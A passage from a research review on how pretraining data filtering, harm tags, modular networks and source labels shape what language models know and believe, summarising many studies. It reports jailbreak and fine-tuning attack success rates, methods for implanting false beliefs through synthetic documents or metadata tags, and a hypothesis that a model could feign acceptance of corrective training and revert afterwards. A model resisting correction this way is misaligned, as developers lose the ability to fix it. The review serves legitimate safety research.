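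A model may also reconstruct what the filter removed. *Beyond Safe Data* tested this with small models in an artificial medical world, where a warning that a drug causes heart failure counts as harmless, but naming such a drug for someone who wants to cause heart failure counts as harmful. The researchers removed all of the harmful text, but the models could still use the warnings to answer harmful requests. They complied with 31% of these requests when the researchers wrote the start of the answer, and with 43% after harmless fine-tuning. Removing the warnings as well brought both rates close to zero, but lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73% to 54%. Real biology may be harder to reconstruct than one-step links between drugs and outcomes, but the example shows why a filter has to cover more than explicitly harmful instructions.

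### When harmful text helps

There is evidence that exposure to toxic language makes a model easier to correct. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus unlabeled text from the 4chan forum, which ranged from 0% to 25% of the training data.

Their explanation is that a model has limited room to represent many concepts. If it rarely sees toxic text, its internal direction for toxicity may overlap with the directions for unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity also disturbs those concepts. More toxic examples should give toxicity a direction of its own. The researchers tested this by steering the models, shifting their internal activations away from toxicity as they generated text. The table gives average toxicity from 0 to 100 on prompts about demographic groups, with the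 model's loss on ordinary web text in brackets. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 41.4 (2.60) | 49.5 (2.62) |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 (2.62) | 29.1 (2.62) |
| Weak steering | 36.3 (2.63) | 16.3 (2.65) |
| Medium steering | 28.3 (2.72) | 8.2 (2.85) |
| Strong steering | 19.8 (2.88) | 2.6 (3.23) |

Adding 4chan text to the training data made the model more toxic before correction but much less toxic after it. Strong steering damaged the 4chan model more than the clean one, so comparing them at equal strength overstates the 4chan model's advantage. But even weak steering of the 4chan model gave lower toxicity than strong steering of the clean model, with far less damage to its predictions. Preference training, a common form of post-training, showed the same pattern, with toxicity of 38.9 for the clean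 model and 27.5 for the 4chan model. With supervised fine-tuning, the gain was less than two points.

The benefit peaked when about 10% of the training data was 4chan text, and larger shares made the steered models somewhat more toxic again. The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker. With strong steering, the GCG attack succeeded on 46% of 200 prompts against the clean model and 38.5% against the model trained with 4chan text, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without steering, it succeeded about 80% of the time against both.

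Li and colleagues also report better results than with the plain-English toxicity labels of Prabhumoye and colleagues, and they see the absence of artificial strings in their training data as an advantage. Labels may still help when a model sees plenty of toxic text. Tagging the 4chan text and then steering the model would test whether labels make toxicity even easier to control.

### Matching the method to the harm

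O'Brien and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these findings by distinguishing knowledge from propensities. Dangerous knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, so removing those documents leaves a gap in what the model knows. Propensities, such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests, don't depend on rare facts. A model can build an insult from ordinary words and learn to follow instructions from harmless examples. A model that has never seen abuse may simply be worse at recognising it.

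O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea on a model from Maini and colleagues whose training data excluded toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than an unfiltered one, and much easier to manipulate with a prompt containing examples of compliance. Both models had only 1.7 billion parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues warn against assuming the result holds for much larger ones.

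Removal therefore suits technical knowledge that few legitimate users need, especially when a developer plans to release the model's weights. Tagging suits harms such as harassment, bigotry and willingness to help with crime, which the model needs to recognise to avoid. Tagging works best when the developer controls how the model generates text. Many harms have elements of both. Fraud, for example, relies on persuasive writing that no filter could remove, but a filter could remove the technical methods it may also involve.

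### Reflections and separable modules

*Beyond Safe Data* criticises placing the tag at random, because the tag can then come before the harmful words it is supposed to mark. Its approach, Safety Reflection Pretraining, instead inserts a short safety verdict after every stretch of up to about 100 words, so that the model learns to judge what it has just read. The training text ends after an unsafe verdict, which teaches the model to stop writing. The researchers used the same verdicts in post-training. The approach needs no special search method.

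In a comparison of 1.7-billion-parameter models, one that saw verdicts in both pretraining and post-training recognised 91% of unsafe answers, compared with 80% for one that saw them only in post-training. Its attack success rate was close to zero after harmless fine-tuning and 7% after harmful fine-tuning. These low rates depend on the provider adding a few safety examples to each customer's training data and prompting the model to begin with a verdict. Without these measures, the rates rose to about 21% and 80%. Like the tag, reflections are therefore poor protection for a model whose weights are public.

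Another option is to keep dangerous knowledge in a part of the network that the developer can switch off. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added small modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it, but the shared part of the network does so only about half the time. A trusted laboratory could then use the model with the virology module, while the public uses the model without it. The label determines which part of the network learns from a text, but the label is not part of the model's input.

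Switching off a module worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. One training run could provide five different combinations of knowledge, which would take five runs with filtering. Modules also worked better than filtering when labels were missing. When the researchers labelled only half the data, the model with its modules switched off predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. The filtered model did as well as an ordinary model after 85%, because the unlabelled papers stayed in its training data. Roland and colleagues suggest that once a module specialises in a subject, it also absorbs much of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject.

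Their test of whether fine-tuning can restore the knowledge used only about half a million tokens, some 600 times fewer than the attack in *Deep Ignorance*. They also did not test how post-training affects the separation. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) addresses this problem with a network that learns which of its parts should handle each token. Its developers fine-tune the complete model, then remove the hazardous parts before public release. They report that the hazardous knowledge does not return during fine-tuning, because the network keeps sending related text to the parts they later remove.

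## Whether models learn which sources to believe during training

Harm tags and filters affect what a model will write and what it knows. Source labels might also affect what a model takes to be true, depending on what it learns from a labelled text.

### Imitating, storing and believing

Suppose members of a forum often write that garlic cures malaria. A model that has learned to imitate the forum writes such posts when given the forum's label. If it has also stored the claim, it can answer a question about what the members recommend for malaria. If it believes the claim, it recommends garlic to a traveller with a fever who has never mentioned the forum.

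Belief here describes a model's behaviour, not inner experience. Researchers also say that a model internalises a text when it treats the content as true in later answers to related questions. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) use three criteria in *Believe It or Not* to distinguish belief from parroting. The model should apply the claim in tasks where it is only indirectly relevant, keep to it when challenged, and represent it internally much as it represents true statements. In one test, they trained a model on the false claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, then checked which temperature it used when writing software for a smart oven.

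Training on text labelled with its source directly rewards only imitation, since a model can predict a forum's posts well without discounting their claims. To learn that a medical journal deserves more trust than the forum, the model needs other text that agrees with the journal and contradicts the forum. It must also apply that lesson to new claims that no other text has confirmed.

### Two tags with different records

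*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) tested whether language models learn which sources to believe during training. In the paper, "implicit meta-learning" means that a model learns how much to learn from a kind of text, although nobody designed the training for that purpose.

The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open base model, on facts about 4,000 famous people. The data included six questions about each person, covering gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. Most of the data used a random string as an alias for the person's name. Short statements linked aliases to names, and each began with a tag that stood for either a reliable or an unreliable source. The tags were also random strings, so the model could learn their meaning only from the training data.

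In stage one, the model trained on tagged statements and, in separate texts, on questions and answers about the same aliases. The answers always fitted the person in a statement with the reliable tag and never fitted the person in a statement with the unreliable tag. In stage two, the model trained on new statements about new aliases, with no questions. The strings and people below illustrate the design.

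| | Reliable tag | Unreliable tag |
|---|---|---|
| Statement in stage one | qwerty xyz Cleopatra | plomhg abc Socrates |
| Question and answer in stage one | What did xyz do? Queen | What was the nationality of abc? France |
| Statement in stage two | qwerty bgn Darwin | plomhg qwe Curie |
| Question in the final test | What did bgn do? | What did qwe do? |
| Answer if the model internalised the statement | Scientist | Scientist |

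The only training text about the alias "bgn" is the statement that links it to Darwin. To answer "scientist", the model has to recall that link and combine it with what it already knows about Darwin. The same goes for "qwe" and Curie. The test counts "scientist" as correct for both, so a model that treated both statements as true would do equally well on both. A lower score for "qwe" means the model made less use of a statement because of its tag. Stage two doesn't reward the model for doing this, because it contains no answers to predict.

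### A small effect, and a puzzle

The model did better on aliases with the reliable tag. The researchers repeated the experiment 20 times with new aliases, tags and groups of people, and found a small but statistically significant difference. The difference was larger when they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias.

The training loss was practically the same for both kinds of statement, so the model had learned to write them equally well. The only difference was how much it used each kind to answer questions. This is good evidence that a model can learn to imitate statements without believing them, although the test covers only the first of Slocum and colleagues' three criteria. For example, nobody challenged the model's answers.

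The unreliable source also influenced the model. In stage one, the model was slightly less accurate with false statements than with no statement, even though the training answers contradicted them.

The researchers also varied how often each tag was right. When both tags were right half the time, the model treated them alike, and it treated them more differently as they became better indicators of truth. When one tag was right 95% of the time and the other was wrong 95% of the time, the model internalised false statements with the good tag more than true statements with the bad one. Yet the training data included five answers about each alias, and five answers contradicting a false statement should have outweighed the good tag's 95% record. So the model had learned to favour a source, but its trust was not calibrated.

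When asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better with a third tag, which it had never seen in stage one, than with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues do not know why, and the reliable tag did better when they merged the two stages. The model may have mainly learned to discount the unreliable source, without giving the reliable one extra credit. If real pretraining worked this way, a website with no track record could influence a model as much as one with an excellent record.

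### When the effect appears

Among Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with size. This may have more to do with larger models' knowledge than with any special ability. A model that doesn't know Socrates was Greek can't tell that a statement about him conflicts with the answers. When the researchers used a puzzle about lists of numbers, which required no such knowledge, even a 70-million-parameter model trained from scratch showed a weak effect.

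In the number puzzle, the statements stopped mattering when the model had many more practice questions about each alias and could do well without them. A source's reputation may therefore matter most for facts that rarely come up elsewhere.

The effect also depended on word order. It was clear when the person's name came last in the statement but mostly disappeared when the name came before the alias, probably because models that learn "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". When the tag came at the end, the effect was weaker on ordinary questions and not significant when the researchers asked for the name, which is a further reason to put a source label before the text.

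The researchers also found the effect in Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, in the larger GPT-Neo models and in an image-recognition network. They count T5-3B, a model with a different design, as another success, but in one experiment in their appendix, accuracy fell during training, and in another, on questions about films and books, there was no visible effect.

### How a tag could change learning

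Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose two explanations, which could both be true. The first concerns gradients. The gradient of a training text is the direction in which changing the model's parameters would raise the loss on that text fastest, so training takes a small step the opposite way. A step on a statement also changes the loss on a related answer, by roughly

−(step size) × (gradient of statement · gradient of answer)

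The dot stands for the inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions. In that case, learning that "bgn" is Darwin also makes the model more likely to call "bgn" a scientist. The hypothesis is that stage one brings the gradients of statements and answers closer together for the reliable tag than for the unreliable one, so each new statement with the reliable tag improves the model's answers more.

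The researchers measured these gradients before the model trained on any of the new statements. The angle between them was indeed smaller for the reliable tag. The distance between them showed no such pattern, which the researchers attribute to the reliable tag's longer gradients.

Earlier theory suggests that training on small batches of text favours parameters for which the gradients of different batches agree. Consistent with this, the effect weakened with larger batches and nearly disappeared when each update used the whole dataset. But the model's overall accuracy also fell, so the batch-size result is inconclusive.

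The second explanation is selective retrieval. The model might store statements with different tags in slightly different places in its parameters, and learn in stage one to retrieve mainly from the place that holds reliable statements. New statements with the same tag as the reliable ones would be stored there too.

To test this, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the model's activations while it answered questions. With the usual word order, the classifiers could not identify which tag had accompanied an alias's statement, or even whether there had been a statement. The tag therefore seems to have its effect while the model is learning the statement, and the model probably doesn't look up the source when it answers. If so, developers may be unable to find out later which of a model's beliefs came from a source they no longer trust.

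Another possible explanation is that the model learned that one tag means "is" and the other means "isn't". Krasheninnikov and colleagues find this reading insightful but doubt that it would have predicted the result. When they skipped stage one and used the actual words "is" and "isn't" as tags, the model internalised the "is" statements more on questions about names but not on questions about people's lives. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) offers a similar explanation, in which the model infers a source's reliability because it would explain the answers in the training data, and treats this as reasoning from facts in earlier training.

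### Matching the more reliable of two news sources

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) describes a related test on a much larger model, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The researchers made up 60 chatbots and two news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave conflicting accounts of what each chatbot does. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included unsourced descriptions that matched one of the two accounts. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20.

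| Unlabelled descriptions that matched TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model clearly learned which source to follow. In the last row, neither source was more reliable, so the 60% roughly indicates how noisy the results are. The test cannot show whether the model's trust was calibrated, because someone who knew that TechNews was right 75% of the time would still do best by always choosing its account.

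The model only had to recall a description. The unlabelled descriptions in training had usually repeated TechNews, so predicting that new ones would do the same is close to imitation. Early experiments that required the model to behave the way the more reliable source described were inconclusive.

### Storing what comes up again

The best-known evidence that models can pick out good sources by themselves comes from measurements of how much knowledge they store. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on biographies of made-up people and estimated how many bits of biographical fact each one stored. A model that saw each fact 100 times stored about 1 bit per parameter.

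They then diluted these useful biographies with seven times as much "junk", drawn from biographies of 100 million other made-up people, most of whom never appeared in training. In some runs, a special token marked the start of each useful text. The table compares the number of useful facts the model stored with the number it stored after 100 exposures and no junk.

| Exposures to each useful fact | Junk, no label | Junk, useful text labelled |
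|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/20 | 1/2 |
| 300 | 1/3 | About the same |
| 600 | 2/3 | Not reported |
| 1,000 | About 3/4 | Not reported |

By these figures, a model with 100 million parameters would store about 100 million bits without junk, 5 million with junk, and 50 million with junk and the label. The label therefore recovers much of the lost capacity, and the model learns from the training data that the labelled text is worth storing.

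But the junk was no less true than the useful text, since both consisted of random facts about people who do not exist. The useful facts differed only in being repeated. Labelling the junk instead also worked, so the label only has to separate the two groups. When the junk was highly repetitive, covering just 1,000 people, it did not reduce how many of the useful facts the model stored.

The model in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment learned which texts contain facts it would need to predict again, and a popular conspiracy site may contain plenty of those. This also fits the MeCo result that random strings worked as well as site names. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest adding domain names to all pretraining text, but their experiment marked all useful text with a single token and did not test real websites of mixed quality.

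### More realistic text

No published experiment appears to have tested implicit meta-learning with real sources in full pretraining. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that they used only toy data. To test it properly, researchers could insert equal numbers of claims invented for the test under the web addresses of a respected reference site and an unreliable forum, then ask the model about them without any source label. Repeating the experiment with the two addresses swapped would show whether any difference in the answers came from the claims themselves.

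The closest thing to an independent replication is *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024), which found that when training texts conflict, models learn more from those that are formal and well spelled, and that this preference is stronger in larger models. The researchers could create new preferences and erase old ones by changing how well texts with a given feature agreed with most of the other data. This supports the idea that models learn which features go with reliable text, if "reliable" means "in agreement with the majority".

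It also gives some support to the hypothesis in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models group truthful writers together, although a careful liar can copy a formal style.

Slocum and colleagues found much less sensitivity to sources. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, a post-trained model, on 40,000 synthetic documents for each false claim. It made no difference whether the documents cited famous people and institutions, made-up ones or none. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief somewhat, but only on some tests.

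The researchers began each document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The warning weakened the model's belief in blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on its belief in more plausible claims. The model easily recognised that the documents were untrustworthy when asked, but it evidently did not apply that ability while learning from them.

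These results suggest that a developer can't rely on a respectable name or a warning to control what a model believes. They don't necessarily contradict implicit meta-learning. The documents repeated each claim thousands of times, which could have masked a small effect. The model also had no equivalent of stage one, in which it could have learned that such warnings go with wrong answers.

Training can teach a model to accept a claim because of where it appears. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on documents about false claims, putting the relevant claim in a metadata tag before each document. They then put new false claims in the tag and counted how often the model acted on them without mentioning the tag. On simple questions, the rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 claims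 and 86% after training on 10,000.

The model's activations showed no sign that it registered the tagged claims as false, although when challenged, it gave them up more readily than claims learned through ordinary training on documents. Sutradhar and Roger developed the method for safety tests, where it can be useful for a model to believe something false. The method also shows that a label can lead a model to accept a claim without judging its source. The label contained the claim itself, so learning to write documents that fit the label was enough to produce something like belief.

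### When models trust the wrong text

In all of these experiments, models come to trust a source when it agrees with other training text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that common misunderstandings and conspiracy theories could mislead a model, because so much text appears to support them. Someone could also deliberately create text that supports a false claim.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) helps explain when this would work. Models trained on contradictory answers tend to favor the correct one, partly because mistakes are usually scattered. If half of the texts give the right answer and the other half are spread evenly over ten wrong ones, a model that merely copies these frequencies gives the right answer a 50% chance and each wrong one 5%, so it seems to favor the truth.

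Errors that follow a pattern are also easier for a model to learn than random ones. When the study made the wrong answer predictable, the correct answer's share of the probability fell from about 5 points above the neutral level to about 7 points below it. The correct answer was still more probable than the wrong answer the pattern selected. A model would be more likely to accept consistent false claims than scattered errors, and that consistency could also make their source look reliable.

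A model that learns which text to learn from could also become harder to correct. Suppose a developer discovers that the model has a false belief and fine-tunes it on corrections. If the corrections resemble text that was unreliable earlier in training, the model might learn to reproduce them without changing its other answers. Gradient alignment could cause this even if the model has no goal of resisting correction.

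Krasheninnikov and colleagues' 2024 paper does not make this argument; its main safety concern is that models might internalise true information about their own training and testing, which could help them behave differently under test. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) do raise the possibility of resistance, as an open question. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on six datasets in turn and found that its activations recorded the order. A simple classifier could tell the first dataset from the last with about 90% accuracy, and with about 63% accuracy after the model was trained for 30 more passes on all the data mixed together. After extra training, a model could itself report which of two stages an alias came from with about 80% accuracy.

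Corrections usually come late in training, so a model could in principle use information about when it learned something to recognise them. The study did not show that any model does so. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of an article describing their method of implanting beliefs before they used the method on it, and found no resistance.

The researchers did find one way to keep training from changing a model's beliefs. They told the model that a set of claims was false, instructed it to pretend they were true, and trained it on conversations in which it did so. Without the instruction, it no longer acted as if the claims were true. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to play a role without changing its ordinary beliefs. If a model also treated a correction as a role, it could give the right answers throughout the corrective training and return to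 the old belief afterwards. Developers would notice only if they tested it with ordinary questions unlike those in the training.

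## Whether models weigh named sources correctly when they answer

After training, a model also receives claims from named sources in questions, search results and web pages. How much a claim should change the model's answer depends on how often its source is right.

### How far a source should move an answer

Suppose a source answers a question with four options. It picks the right one with probability 0.7 and otherwise errs evenly, so each wrong option has a 0.1 chance of being its pick. If it picks B, that pick was seven times as likely if B is right as if any given rival is right. The pick therefore favours B over each rival by 7 to 1. For a source that is right with probability r, the factor is

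r ÷ ((1 − r) / 3) = 3r / (1 − r)

A model with calibrated trust multiplies the odds of B by this factor and keeps the relative probabilities of the other three options the same. If it gave B a 25% chance beforehand, it should now give B 70%. If it gave B only 10%, the odds rise from 1:9 to 7:9, a probability of about 44%.

At r = 0.25 the factor is 1, so the pick should have no effect. Below that, the pick counts against the option, and if the source is always wrong, its pick is ruled out. The calculation assumes the source has information the model has not already used. If both got their answer from the same web page, the source's agreement adds no evidence.

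### Hints from sources with a stated accuracy

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, compared two small reasoning models with this benchmark. They told each model that a predictor was correct with a certain probability and otherwise chose evenly among the wrong options, then gave the predictor's answer. They ran each of 200 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, at least 200 times with and without the prediction to see how often each model chose the predicted option. The table converts their average results into factors by which the odds of choosing that option rose.

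| Stated accuracy | Calibrated factor | Gemma 4 E2B | Qwen 3.5 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| 25% | 1 | 4.9 | 14.8 |
| 50% | 3 | 5.0 | 18.0 |
| 75% | 9 | 5.4 | 27.1 |
| 95% | 57 | 6.8 | 54.0 |
| 100% | No limit | 8.2 | 81.9 |

A predictor no better than chance made Qwen choose the predicted option in 85% of runs, up from 49%, and made Gemma choose it in 72%, also up from 49%. Both models even moved towards the picks of a predictor that was supposedly always wrong.

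Gemma hardly distinguished between predictors, so it gave too much weight to useless ones and far too little to excellent ones. Qwen gave almost exactly the right weight to predictors with 95% accuracy, but this looks like a coincidence because it overreacted at every lower accuracy from 0% to 75%. A test at a single level of accuracy could therefore make a badly calibrated model look well calibrated.

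The models could lower the odds of an option when a source explicitly rejected it. After "A professor thinks the answer is not (X)", the odds of X fell by a factor of about 22 in Qwen and 4.5 in Gemma. But the models did not infer from a source's poor record that they should ignore its pick or treat it as evidence against that option.

The models ranked sources sensibly but updated by the wrong amount. A professor's suggestion multiplied the odds of the suggested option by about 47 in Qwen and 31 in Gemma, and a dog's by 11 and 8. A suggestion from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the odds by about half. On average, the shift was roughly the same whatever the option's starting probability, as Bayes' rule requires.

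Guo and colleagues suggest that post-training may cause the problem. When they rewarded a small artificial model equally for following an informative source and an uninformative one, it learned to follow both. They could not check this explanation on the real models because they had no intermediate versions of them. If it is right, source labels in pretraining would not solve the problem, because post-training would bring it back.

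The accuracy test covers only two models with about 2 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. People also rarely mention a prediction they consider worthless, so the models may have treated the mention itself as a recommendation.

### Real news sites with outside ratings

Real sources seldom come with a stated accuracy. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) introduces Learn2Discern, a benchmark built around 132 news sites, with reliability scores that combine several outside ratings. To separate the effects of popularity and reliability, the benchmark uses equal numbers of sites from three levels of popularity and two of reliability.

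The model first answered a numerical question, such as what Angola's teacher-to-pupil ratio was in 1984. It was then shown a figure attributed to a particular site and answered again. This figure was either correct or a third, half, double or triple the true value.

A model that weighs sources well should generally change its answer more for a more reliable site. Across 13 models and nearly 670,000 trials, the correlation between the size of the change and the site's reliability ranged from 0.02 to 0.06, where 1 would mean the rankings matched perfectly. In comparisons with the same question and the same size of error, the more reliable site had the larger effect only 51% or 52% of the time. Popularity mattered about twice as much as reliability, but both had little effect. Larger and newer models were better at accepting figures that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at favouring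 reliable sites.

A model can fail this test by misjudging the site or by ignoring a correct judgement. To separate these failures, Ashkinaze and colleagues had models rate each site before answering again. The ratings correlated with the outside scores at 0.41, so they were partly accurate, but many were wrong. The changes in the models' answers correlated with their own ratings at 0.46, so the models made only partial use of those ratings. The second figure may overstate that use, because the models had already seen the site's claim when they rated the site. An implausible claim could have lowered both the rating and the change.

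Labelled pretraining has a better chance of correcting a model's misjudgements about sources than of making the model use its judgements when it answers. The labels show the model which site published which text, but the training directly rewards only imitation. Asking for a rating before the answer helped somewhat, raising the correlation with the outside scores to 0.09.

A perfect correlation would be the wrong target on this benchmark, because four out of five figures were false whichever site they were attributed to. A model that could already answer correctly should therefore have ignored reliable and unreliable sites alike. A site's record on news may also be a poor guide to its accuracy on school statistics from 1984. But the models did not just keep to correct answers they already had. When they changed a wrong answer, they moved away from the truth slightly more often than towards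 it.

### When the source is the only clue

The type of source affects a model's answer more clearly when the model has no other basis for choosing. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about an invented person, building or event. The sources were also invented, so the models could react only to their type. Most models preferred government agencies and newspapers to individuals and social media users. Repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference, although repetition adds no independent evidence.

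In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model favoured one kind of source when answering questions but named the other as more credible when asked directly. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) describes a similar mismatch for credentials such as an outlet's age and number of followers. A developer who only asks a model which sources it trusts may therefore get a misleading answer.

In *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, reasoning models were better than other models at telling reliable documents from unreliable ones. Models generally did worse on real news articles than on artificial pairs such as a New York Times article and a 4chan post. The real articles were more alike in style, so models may judge a source partly by its style.

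### News brands in images

Some models read pages as images, where a newspaper's name or logo shows the source. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) made screenshots of six neutral articles and changed only the newspaper's name at the top. They then asked a 7-billion-parameter model whether this was "a credible, trustworthy news source" and measured how strongly it favoured "yes" over "no".

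The model's ranking of eight outlets, with the New York Times first and the National Enquirer last, closely followed professional ratings (correlation 0.88). With only eight outlets, the estimate is very uncertain, and its 95% interval runs from 0.26 to 1.00. The model was also clearly wrong to place the Daily Mail above the Daily Mirror, since the professional raters consider the Mirror more reliable.

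Liao and Cao then varied the articles, giving some good sourcing and others warning signs. The brand affected the judgement about 1.8 times as much as the content did, and a respected brand could make an article with warning signs count as credible. They present this as a failure to weigh the evidence, but the question was about the news source, so it was partly right to give the brand more weight. Asking whether a particular claim in the article was true would have been a better test of misplaced trust.

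Training seems to matter as well as size. Of two models with about 7 billion parameters, one showed a gap between its judgements of the best and worst outlets almost five times as large as the other's. Liao and Cao attribute this to the models' pretraining data, though the models differ in other ways too. The models formed these associations without anyone deliberately labelling sources, so a test of labelled pretraining has to show an improvement over what models already learn from ordinary text.

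### Trust that depends on the claim

A single reliability score per source is too simple, since a site that is reliable on medicine may be unreliable on films. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, tested how far six models generalize from a source's track record. The prompt described two villagers who forecast the river level each week. One was right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10.

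If a new forecast has two equally likely outcomes, these records justify about 90% confidence in one forecaster and 50% in the other, a gap of 40 points. The models' gaps ranged from 16 to 41 points, so some came close to 40 and others gave the records too little weight. The models did better than those in the hint-following study, perhaps because they were mostly much larger or because they could see each success and failure.

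Guan then had the forecasters explain other events, such as a recurring fever. Five of the six models trusted the better forecaster more, by 18 to 30 points, when the explanation was a natural cause such as conditions in the goat pens. When the explanation was spirits from the burial ground, the gap was at most 6 points. Most models rated spiritual claims as very unlikely to begin with, but for four of these five the difference remained when the prompt told the model it was a villager in a place where spirits exist.

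The story doesn't include the true causes, so neither pattern is an error by itself. One could also argue that success with river levels is weak evidence of reliability on fevers, and that the models extended the record too far. In labelled pretraining, a web address identifies a site but not the subjects on which it is reliable, so the model would have to learn those from the text.

As far as their developers have disclosed, none of the models in these studies was trained with deliberate source labels. The studies measure the problem that labels might address, but do not test whether labels help.

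### Teaching a model to cite from memory

In related work, researchers have trained models to report where they learned a fact. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) attached a unique identifier to each of 100,000 artificial documents. Each document listed facts about several made-up people, and its identifier combined the first letters of their surnames, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh".

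A 1.1-billion-parameter model, already pretrained on ordinary text, first continues training on the documents and their identifiers. It then practises answering questions about only half of the documents, giving an identifier after each answer. The test questions cover the other half, so the model must cite documents it never practised citing.

Whether the model learned to name the source of a fact depended on where the identifier was placed. Putting it at the start of the document, where MeCo puts its label, failed. A label there helps a model predict the text but does not train it to trace a fact back to its source. A single identifier at the end also failed, apparently because the model linked it to the whole document and not to individual facts. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked. Among correctly answered questions, the model's first choice of document was right 47.3%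 of the time, compared with 39.8% when the identifiers were random numbers.

Repeating the identifier lengthened the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. An alternative that added less text kept one identifier at the end and had the model recite the rest of the document before citing it. Citation also required training on several copies of each document, each with its sentences in a different order.

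Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, moved to real text and used document titles as identifiers. Just adding the title after each passage worked poorly, so they generated practice material that asked the model what a named document says and which document supports a statement. The table shows the percentage of citations that were correct for a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Source of the answers | Title after the text | Practice in both directions |
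|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1 | 30.9 |
| General web pages | 8.9 | 29.3 |
| Scientific papers | 2.4 | 32.6 |
| New fictional documents | 2.4 | 24.4 |

The practice material had about seven times as many tokens as the original documents, but roughly seven in ten citations were still wrong. In a separate experiment, accuracy was still rising at the largest amount tested, 16 times the original text. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered far more questions correctly but got no citations right for web pages or scientific papers. It was at some disadvantage because the researchers restricted only their own models to titles in the collection.

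A model can know a document without being able to cite it reliably. After many repetitions of the fictional documents, a model without the practice material could name a document from the document's full text 75% of the time, but from the model's own answer to a question only 6% of the time. With the practice material, the figures were 95% and 54%.

A coarser method names the dataset rather than the document. In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models to add a dataset tag to their answers when the prompt contained a special debugging token. The tags were right about 96% of the time across five datasets. A separate small classifier was right about 98% of the time, so much of the task may be recognising a subject or style. Mo and colleagues do not know whether the method would work with millions of overlapping sources. They also warn that someone could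 train a model to give false tags that make invented claims look credible.

### Why a correct citation is not calibrated trust

A model can cite a source correctly and still give it too much weight. If a model recommends garlic for malaria and correctly names the forum that the claim came from, the user can look at the forum and reject the advice, but the model should have given the forum far less weight. Citation training rewards naming a document that contains the claim, whether or not the claim is true.

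Even a citation that looks right may not show where an answer came from. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested models that had passages in the prompt to cite. The researchers changed a fact in every passage that contained it, so a model that gave the original answer must have relied on memory. The four Qwen and Llama models, which had 3 to 14 billion parameters, treated citations as part of an answer's format, attaching them to 89% to 100% of such answers even though no passage supported them.

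Citation from memory could still contribute to calibrated trust if a model named its source, rated that source and adjusted its confidence accordingly. Learn2Discern gives some support for the rating step. But errors at each step would carry over to the next, and a model that usually cites the wrong document would often adjust its confidence for the wrong reason.

### How to test the remedy

To test whether labels teach a model which sites to trust, researchers could pretrain three matched models on the same text in the same order, one with no labels, one with each site's name, and one with a random string for each site. A better-informed model might reject more false claims without having learned anything about which sites to trust. In the MeCo experiments, random strings improved general learning as much as real names did, so comparing the model trained on names with the one trained on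 random strings would separate the two explanations.

All three models would need some unlabelled text and the same post-training. They would also need tests before and after post-training, in case it causes the excessive response to hints. Models of about 8 billion parameters would be large enough to compare with the smaller ones in Learn2Discern, and Gao and colleagues have already trained labelled models of that size. Each model would need several runs, because the correlations on that benchmark differ by only a few hundredths.

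The researchers would then give every model the same trust benchmark. The questions should name sites in ordinary sentences, because users will not supply training labels. Learn2Discern's rating step would show whether the labels improve the models' ratings of sites, their use of those ratings, or both.

Another set of four-option questions could measure calibration directly. For each site and subject, the researchers would find the share r of published answers that were right and convert it into a factor, 3r / (1 − r). If models learn calibrated trust from labels, the model trained with real site names should come closest to those factors, including a factor of 1 for sites that do no better than chance.

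## Resistance to manipulation when the label can be forged

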